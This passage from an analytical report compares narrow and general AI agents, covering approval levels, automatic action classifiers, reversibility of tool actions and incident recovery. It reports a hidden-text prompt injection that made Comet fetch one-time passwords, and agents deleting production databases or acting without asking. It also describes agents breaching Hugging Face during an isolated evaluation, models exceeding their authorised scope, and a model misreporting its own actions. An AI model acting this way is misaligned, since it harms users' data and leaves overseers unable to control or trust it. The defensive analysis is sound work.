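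The company that deploys such an agent is usually responsible to its customers for the agent's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after a chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares.

Other firms sell software for building narrow agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reports that HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, offers templates that customers fill in to create agents. These agents require approval for their actions by default, but an agent triggered by a change to a record can run in the background without approval. They work mostly on the customer's internal databases, and their tools and user roles limit what they can access.

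Responsibility is harder to assign here than for a robotaxi. Waymo writes the software, owns the cars and sets the limits within which they drive. HubSpot, by contrast, can't foresee every use of its templates, and its customer can't inspect the underlying model, which comes from OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither HubSpot nor its customer fully controls the deployed agent or sees the other's contribution.

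Medicine has some of the clearest examples of narrow autonomy. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software then called IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Clinics may use it only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and only with a specified camera. Patients see an eye specialist if the software detects more than mild disease, and otherwise return for another test in a year. The maker carries malpractice insurance for the software's diagnoses.

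In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The system may renew only medicines that a patient already takes, from a list of common drugs that excludes those most likely to be abused. It refers doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctors had to review the first renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone in that class, much as Tesla put employees in its first taxis. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for the system.

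Software teams can create the same arrangement by giving a coding agent a single ticket, such as one bug report. The agent works on a copy of the code in a sandbox, runs the tests and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change for colleagues to review. Anthropic reports that one team at Adobe uses an agent to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in over 30 languages, and that the team's engineers review the finished pull requests. At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, agents work overnight on research and leave pull requests for the morning.

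Both companies use Claude Code, which can do much else, so they, not its developer, chose the narrow domain. Their engineers still supervise, but they review the finished result instead of each command. A reviewer who accepts a change takes responsibility for it and has to understand it well enough to do so.

### What organisations have put into service

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most narrow agents don't run for long without human intervention. Its evidence, collected from April to November 2025, comes from a survey and from interviews with 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six with pilots. The survey received 306 valid responses, and the paper analyses the 86 that concerned agents in production or pilot use.

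Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, as in the earlier example, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for a fifty-step run. The teams limited the number of steps partly because problems were complex and the model's plans could vary from one run to the next.

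Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the order of their agents' steps in advance. One agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifying risks, always in that order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests.

The teams also restricted what the agents could do. One agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems can read data and file bug reports, but can't change the systems it examines. Another has only the permissions of the employee using it. About half of the surveyed agents (52%) serve the organisation's own staff, and interviewees said they started with internal users because mistakes were less serious and experts were nearby.

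Two teams use a second model to score the agent's answers and send low-confidence ones to experts. They also have people check a random sample of the high-confidence answers. This check can catch errors that the escalation Safin and Balta described would miss, because an agent won't refer a case to a person if it is confidently wrong.

Most of these agents are both narrow and supervised, like traffic-jam assistance on a freeway. Even when an agent serves outside customers, it typically helps an expert who checks its output. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle even as the technology matures.

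The researchers caution against treating their percentages as estimates for the whole industry. They recruited through their own professional networks and Berkeley-linked events, companies could decline to take part, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Steps also differ in size, since one might be looking up an address and another drafting a contract. And the survey ended before the makers of the largest coding agents began replacing approval prompts with automatic checks.

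### General assistants that ask first

Staufer and colleagues selected agents in nearly the opposite way. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were publicly available at the end of 2025, widely used or made by a major developer, and able to handle general tasks. Their inventory shows how much control the makers of broad agents leave to the user, but not how common narrow agents are, because it excludes agents that only write code or analyse legal documents.

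The inventory has 12 chat assistants, five browser agents and 13 business platforms. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence, and didn't test how the agents behave. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on the entries.

The chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3, completing one set of actions and then waiting for the user. The command-line agents asked before editing files or running commands. Browser agents worked at levels 4 and 5, and most stopped only for risky steps such as logging in or paying. Business platforms were at level 1 or 2 while an employee set up an agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, starting when an email arrived or a database changed.

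Not every general agent followed the supervised strategy, even in 2025. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, ran without approval steps once the user gave it a task. Four of the 30 products could act autonomously but had no documented way for the user to stop them. Arranging the products in the same four corners as the cars would put at least one in the bottom-right corner, which was empty for cars.

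| | Narrow range of tasks | Broad range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves steps or results** | Agent that recommends repairs for engineers to carry out; most agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed | ChatGPT agent; Claude Code with approval prompts |
| **No approval of each step** | Retinal screening; HubSpot agents with automatic triggers | Comet; Claude Code in its newer automatic mode |

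A software company can offer full autonomy in a broad domain just by leaving out the approval prompts, and it needs no permit to do so. The sale of such a product is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than the presence of a driverless car on the street.

OpenAI's early agents were closer to Tesla's approach. Operator, released in early 2025, used a web browser for the user, and Feng and colleagues place it at level 2. In July, OpenAI combined Operator with deep research, a tool that writes long reports from online sources, to make ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said users had wanted those abilities together, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent*.

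ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT agent asked for permission before "actions of consequence", and that the user could interrupt it, take over its browser or stop it. Staufer and colleagues put it at levels 2 to 4. They also noted that the person supervising it may not realise that a request will have real consequences, because the same chat window can answer a question or carry out a purchase.

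### How automatic checks replaced the prompts

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every edit and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this was safe, but it meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away unless they switched off all the checks. During 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI introduced options between these two extremes, and their general agents began to take on longer tasks.

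| Date in 2026 | Release | Who checks the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI adds Auto-review to Codex, its coding agent | A separate agent, when Codex wants to act outside its sandbox |
| 22 April | OpenAI launches workspace agents, which teams share | The team decides which steps need approval |
| 9 July | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, which acts across a user's apps and files | The user gives the goal, and the agent completes the smaller steps independently |
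| 14 August | Anthropic makes auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans | A classifier reviews each action |
| Late October | Anthropic extends the default to most Claude apps on those plans | An automated check reviews each action |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex users previously had to choose between approving actions frequently and giving the agent full access without oversight. With Auto-review, most actions run inside the sandbox without review, and a reviewing agent decides on the rest. It approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. Codex then stops for a person about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

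Codex still prompts the user for permission to use each app when it operates other programs on their computer, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

Anthropic's classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks one, Claude usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approvals. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

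Auto mode moves a user who had been approving every step to what Feng calls level 4, where the agent contacts her only when something blocks it. But for the many people who had been skipping permission checks, the classifier adds supervision. Auto mode also ignores any of their own approval rules that would allow almost any command.

The classifier's miss rate for harmful commands is hard to establish. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 7% of them after it was improved, down from 12%. Apollo kept one set of attacks secret, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the classifier to the test. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would be likely to do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't estimate the miss rate in normal use.

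Companies also have a commercial reason to remove prompts. Anthropic says team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. The customers who chose it may already have been the most productive, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

### What users do with general agents

Users were letting agents do more without approval before the companies changed the defaults. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for about 750 sessions let it run without approvals in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the share among new users.

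The median turn, from a user's message to Claude's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The increase continued smoothly between model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models were only part of the cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

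Anthropic found support for this among its own employees. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both changes could come from better software, more experienced users or a change in the tasks people chose.

The study also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that outside customers had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of the simplest actions but 67% of those in complex tasks, where the agent has more chances to go wrong and checking every step takes longer.

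Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could see only the requests sent to its own models, so the data may miss reviews that a customer's staff did later. The sample also measures actions rather than products, so an agent that edits hundreds of files counts for more than one that answers a single question.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, and more than 5 million people were using Codex every week by July 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

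Coding is a good place to reduce supervision. Pan and colleagues describe it as a rare kind of work in which compilers and tests quickly show whether the result is right. When an agent handles insurance, a mistake may be discovered only when the insurer loses money or the patient's approval is late. Programmers' habits are therefore a poor guide to how safely people in other jobs could give up permission prompts, although ChatGPT Work and the newer Claude apps extend the same methods to them.

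General agents are therefore becoming more autonomous while still handling as many kinds of task, which Tesla hasn't managed with its cars. Their makers limit them mostly by forbidding certain actions. In auto mode, Claude Code may work on any project but can't send a user's private code or passwords to an outside destination.

Anthropic recommends that people still review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to systems customers rely on. The program doesn't enforce this, so the user has to recognise such a change, just as a Tesla owner has to judge whether Autosteer is "intended" for a particular road.

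Business customers can set tighter limits on their agents. The agents described in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) run in the cloud and keep working when nobody is at a computer. The team chooses each agent's tools, data and actions, and can require approval for steps such as editing a spreadsheet or sending an email. A team could use the same product to build a narrow agent that runs alone or a broad one that often asks permission.

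### The case for specialised agents

Aram Vardanyan, who founded a company that sells a browser agent, argues in *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) that making general agents more capable won't make them safe. He draws on a year of running a browser agent in customers' logged-in browsers. His main objection to them is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes.

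Security researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this on Comet. They put instructions on a web page in white text on a white background. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it followed the hidden instructions and took actions on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. The attack worked because Comet could reach both the untrusted page and the private account.

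Filters and better models can make such attacks less likely to succeed, but can't rule them out. Vardanyan considers even a 1% vulnerability rate unacceptable for an agent with full access to someone's bank, email and employer. He would give each agent a specialised job and enforce its limits in ordinary code. For example, an agent that fills in forms on one website doesn't need access to email, and without it, no hidden instruction can make the agent read a password there. These limits work like a geofence, which keeps a car inside its permitted area whether or not its software could drive safely outside it.

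Later tests cast some doubt on his pessimism. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents that could use a browser. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

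The 720 failed attacks were ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, so they aren't independent. If each scenario counts only once, the shortcut from the mileage calculation rules out success rates above about 4% (3 / 72), which doesn't meet Vardanyan's standard. With 720 independent failures, the limit would be about 0.4% (3 / 720). The attacks were also developed against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would adapt them to the new ones.

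Vardanyan's evidence that specialisation improves performance is weaker than his evidence that it improves security. His agent completed about 85% of 53 varied browser challenges, compared with about 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. Such a broad set of challenges mainly tests general ability, so the result supports his engineering methods more than his claim that specialised agents, which he sells, perform better.

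### Could general models make narrow products obsolete?

The opposing view is that companies shouldn't bother building narrow agents because a general one will soon do the same job. OpenAI has replaced its own narrower products with broader ones, which is evidence for this view. Operator and deep research became parts of ChatGPT agent. That product is no longer available either, and OpenAI directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks (*ChatGPT agent*).

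Most narrow products also already run on general models. Fourteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used models without training them further for the task, and two of those teams said the standard models met their needs. Almost all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' inventory depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. If a product consists of little more than instructions to one of these models, its customers could eventually write the instructions themselves, as Adobe's team did with Claude Code.

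But much of a narrow agent's value comes from the fixed order of steps, the restricted tools, the tests and the people who handle difficult cases, and better models don't automatically improve these. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that a new model can break an agent built around the old one, so they had to keep running both models.

If agents could run longer and more reliably, the case for fixed steps would weaken, and the survey's ten-step limits may already be out of date for coding. Products would be harder to replace where buyers need proof of performance on a particular job and a company that accepts responsibility for it. A general model that read retinal photographs as well as the authorised software would still need its own trial, authorisation and insurance against mistakes.

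## How agent failures are contained and undone

The restricted tools that make a narrow agent hard to replace also limit the harm it can do. When an agent makes an error, its owner goes through the same four stages of correction as a car company, but can sometimes also undo the error.

### What limits an agent

A company can limit an agent's task, its tools and permissions, or its environment. The retailer in the opening example might instruct its refund agent to handle only refunds, build the payment tool to reject anything over $200, and run the agent in a sandbox with no connection to the payroll system.

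Of the three limits, only the instruction depends on the model following it. But people have to set the other two correctly, and in several of the 2026 failures they had set them too loosely or not at all.

### Checking actions before they run

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tests a way of restricting an agent with typed actions, which are predefined operations, such as "create client", with a fixed form for their inputs. The model reads a user's request and proposes an action, but it can't access the database directly.

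Sohail and Haider built their system into an application for managing customers. The system first hides from the model every action the current user isn't allowed to take. It checks the inputs of a proposed action against the rules for the application's ordinary forms and reports any missing fields to the model. If a request to update "John" matches three clients, the system returns all three and changes nothing until the user picks one. It holds multi-step tasks until the user approves them. Finally, the application's own code makes the change, with its usual security checks.

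They put 25 requests through this system, then repeated them with the hiding, checking and approval switched off. The model in both runs was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The restricted version completed 23 of the 25 tasks and made no unsafe changes. The unrestricted version completed 17 and twice changed the record of the wrong client. The paper's percentages imply these counts for each type of request:

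| Type of request | Requests | Completed, restricted | Completed, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action the user isn't allowed to take | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Missing information | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Name that matches several records | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Several steps | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Record in another workspace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary request | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Action not yet published to the agent | 2 | 2 | 2 |

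(For a forbidden action, "completed" means that the change did not happen.)

Almost all of the difference comes from ambiguous names and multi-step tasks. Without the restrictions, the application's own security still blocked the unauthorised actions and the changes to other workspaces. It couldn't stop the two unsafe changes, because the user was allowed to edit every client and the inputs were valid. In one case, the model picked the wrong John and reported success.

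Sohail and Haider tested their own system in one application with six actions, running each request once per condition. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of six or more completed tasks about 7% of the time, and would put both unsafe changes in the unrestricted run about a quarter of the time. By the shortcut from the mileage calculation, 25 requests without an unsafe change rule out only rates above about 12% (3 / 25). The requests also weren't typical, since Sohail and Haider designed most of them to provoke failures. A better model than GPT-4o-mini might have asked which John the user meant without prompting from the system.

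The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of narrower scope from the effect of human supervision. A person stepped in on eight of the 25 requests in the restricted run and on none in the unrestricted run. When the user chose the right John from a list, the restriction worked by bringing her back into the task. Sohail and Haider planned to switch the protections off one at a time but left that for later work, so it isn't clear which protection mattered most.

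Typed actions can also contain mistakes of their own. One badly written form caused five failures in a row before the developers corrected it.

Larger tests of restricted agents mostly measure resistance to attack or obedience to rules. Sohail and Haider summarise several. Progent, a system for setting an agent's privileges, reduced the success rate of attacks to 0% on several benchmarks without making the agent less useful. The Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a written policy, had the same result against attempts to talk an agent into breaking its rules, provided the policy was strict. These tests don't compare how often a scoped agent and a general assistant would make ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong customer, on the same work.

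### Which actions can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five classes by how far a person could reverse their effects, and suggests a rule for how freely an agent may act in each class.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 333 | Act alone |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | 31 | Act, then notify |
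| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | 18 | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | No recovery possible | 115 | Never act alone |

By this count, 115 of the 203 tools that change anything (57%) are irreversible. Sufi reviewed 148 of these draft labels with the help of an AI system and agreed with only 75. In 67 of the other cases, he put the tool in a class that was harder to undo, so the number of irreversible tools could be too low.

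According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, an agent or user has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a sent message therefore doesn't fully undo it once someone has read it. Human approval doesn't change whether an action can be undone because, as Safin and Balta point out, reversibility depends on the action itself.

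Restoring a backup can erase later work along with an agent's mistake. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a second edit changed another paragraph, and the experimenters then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed both edits in all four versions of the file. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the second edit, but it had to leave the file unchanged when both edits affected the same line. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added.

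When an agent can't exactly undo an action, it may still be able to offset it. Database researchers described a method for this, the saga, in 1987, and others have adapted it to AI agents, according to *POLAR* (2026). The software pairs each action with another that offsets it, and runs the offsetting actions in reverse order if the task fails. For example, an agent arranging a trip would cancel the flight it had booked if it couldn't find a hotel.

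Cancelling a flight may not bring back the money. *NaSh* (2025), a paper about a command line that uses a language model, distinguishes services that allow a reversal only within a time limit from those that reverse the action but keep the payment. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a wrong notification and can only follow it with a cancellation message. When several agents work at once, offsetting one agent's actions may require coordination with the others, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

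Designers also have to decide how to treat a tool with no known reversal. Waghmare and Sufi classify it as irreversible until someone shows otherwise. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that assumes such a tool has no side effects, so recovery would not undo any changes the tool had made. Treating the tool as irreversible is safer but produces more approval prompts.

### What a delay is worth

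A company can delay an irreversible action so that staff have time to cancel it. Suppose the refund agent issues ten wrongful refunds a day, nobody checks them, and the retailer takes three days to withdraw the agent's permission to pay. By the earlier formula, 30 wrongful refunds get through. If the retailer holds each payment for two days, only the first day's ten get through, and staff can cancel the other 20.

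With a holding period of *H* days, the number of errors that get through becomes

*r* × (1 − *c*) × (*T* − *H*),

or zero if the company contains the failure within the holding period. This assumes that staff can find the wrongful refunds among the valid ones, which requires a reliable log. The delay also has a price, since every honest customer waits two more days.

Asking a person before every risky action also takes time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to count how often their system would have asked. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without a prompt. The system would have stopped all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify, though it would have caught 11 of them only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible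 way for data to leak. A looser rule that asked only about the most serious actions would have left 312 of the 770 runs uninterrupted but stopped only nine of the harmful actions. The replay doesn't show how people would have answered, and users of coding agents approve nearly all the prompts they see.

### Two deleted databases

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code in February 2026 to set up a website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file that records what already exists. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began building it again. Grigorev saw an implausibly long list of new resources and cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

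Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file over, which also listed the live systems of a separate online course platform, and he didn't notice the agent start to use it. The agent then proposed deleting everything through Terraform, because Terraform had created it. Grigorev thought this was logical and didn't stop it. The command destroyed the course platform, including two and a half years of homework and the automatic backups.

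Although Grigorev was supervising and knew the system well, he caught only the first error, because the list looked wrong. He missed the second because the explanation sounded right. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, which would have limited the damage, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Amazon's cloud support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reported the recovery. Grigorev then stopped letting the agent run commands, and began reviewing every plan and running every destructive action himself. He set up backups outside Terraform's control and a nightly test that restores one of them, and he turned on deletion protection. Running commands had been the general agent's main advantage for this work, so these changes limited it to giving advice.

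Two months later, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. According to *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* (Kamel, 2026), the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it without asking. PocketOS was down for about 30 hours while staff rebuilt records from payments and emails, and the company appeared to have permanently lost its recent data.

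Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered all of it. Abdelwahab reported the recovery for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware confirmed it. The agent had used a credential with access to the entire account. Railway also offered credentials limited to one project, but Abdelwahab admits that the company hadn't made clear which kind to choose.

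Railway already delayed deletions that customers made on its website by 48 hours, but deletions requested by another program took effect immediately. In the forum thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a customer who had lost data this way on 13 April asked for help, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, including those of backups, only after the PocketOS case became public later that month.

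Railway's delay protected every customer, whichever agent they used, whereas Grigorev's new rules protected one engineer. A host that controls the service can contain a failure across all copies of an agent, much as Waymo can, even if the agent's maker does nothing. In Sohail and Haider's system, the application's operator has similar control because it publishes the list of actions the agent can take and can go back to an earlier version.

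Staged changes worked in a later Railway case. In May a customer wrote in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that Railway's own agent had erased his data.

According to Railway's automated reply, the agent had only staged the deletion for review, and nobody had applied it. The customer had believed the agent's incorrect description of what it had done.

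Other owners recovered less. In July, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of editing on a television series (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). These accidents also happen too fast for a person to interrupt. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*.

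### Failures inside OpenAI

AI developers have also had to contain agents that went beyond their limits during testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that staff had begun to use internally. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and gave users more control before restoring limited access. It also began monitoring whole sessions, because a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor can pause a session, and that OpenAI changed the training after finding that the model remembered instructions less reliably in long runs.

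A more serious failure happened the same month. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

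OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It then strengthened the isolation of its test environments, reduced agents' privileges and improved its logs, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. It also set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. SmarterX estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

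On 20 September another agent in training reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, within the 30-minute target, but the company took about two and a half hours more to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added safeguards. Waymo could withdraw from freeways and keep its city rides, but OpenAI had no single type of task to withdraw because the failure could recur wherever those models used tools.

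OpenAI contained its next problem before release. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October, because in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, which may also make it more likely to exceed its limits. The problem is not yet fixed, and OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression.

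The model also gave less accurate accounts of its own actions, so a user who reads only the agent's summary may not learn that it went out of scope. Logs generated by the tools are more reliable evidence of what the agent did.

More capable models have not reliably been better at staying within their limits. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the released version of GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. These simulations don't measure how often the model would do this in ordinary work.

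### Where the driving comparison breaks down

A driverless car in difficulty can usually pull over, which is safer than driving on, but stopping an agent may leave its task half done. Grigorev was right to intervene the first time, but the cancelled operation left duplicates, and the clean-up that followed destroyed his database. An agent stopped after charging a customer but before recording the order leaves a similar problem. Designers therefore need to choose safe stopping points in advance, such as the end of a batch that the software can either complete or reverse as a whole.

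Restarting an agent is also risky. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's memory from the changes it has made in the world. An operator can reset the memory to an earlier point, but that doesn't undo the changes. If the agent paid a supplier after that point, it could pay again.

The comparison between a geofence and a software permission is also imperfect. People set both boundaries in software, but a car can measure its physical position and has to drive across the boundary to leave. An agent can reach a live database from a test environment in one step if its credential allows it, and the two systems may look almost identical. PocketOS's agent was in the right environment but had the wrong permission. An operator can check a geofence on a map, but to check an agent's scope it has to trace every credential, every connected program and everything those programs can do in turn.

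A wrong edit in a saved document is easier to repair than a dented car, so unsupervised work is more acceptable for some agents than for any vehicle. This holds only while the error can be undone, and an agent can make a recoverable error permanent by sending the result to someone.

### Scoped and general agents by stage

| Stage | Scoped agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Catching** | Fixed rules reject forbidden or malformed actions, but not a valid action on the wrong record | A user or an automatic check judges each action, often without knowing its full effect |
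| **Noticing** | Similar tasks produce comparable logs, so an unusual number of refunds stands out | Tasks differ, so developers need to monitor whole sessions |
| **Containing** | The operator withdraws one tool, and staff take over the work | The developer pauses a model or a whole class of tools, or users change their own settings |
| **Curing** | Engineers correct a rule and rerun past cases | The developer may have to retrain the model, and an improvement elsewhere can bring the fault back |

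The biggest advantage of a scoped agent is probably that its failures are easier to contain. A retailer that withdraws its agent's permission to pay loses one service, which its staff know how to do themselves. When OpenAI paused tool use, it interrupted every kind of work that depended on tools. A general assistant's failures can be just as easy to contain if its user gives it narrow credentials and a separate environment for each job, as Claude advised Grigorev to do.

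The reported incidents can't show how much safer scoped agents are. Most of them involve general coding agents, which millions of people use and whose failures can be spectacular. A scoped agent that sends 200 refunds to the wrong customers might never make the news, and its owner has little reason to disclose the error.
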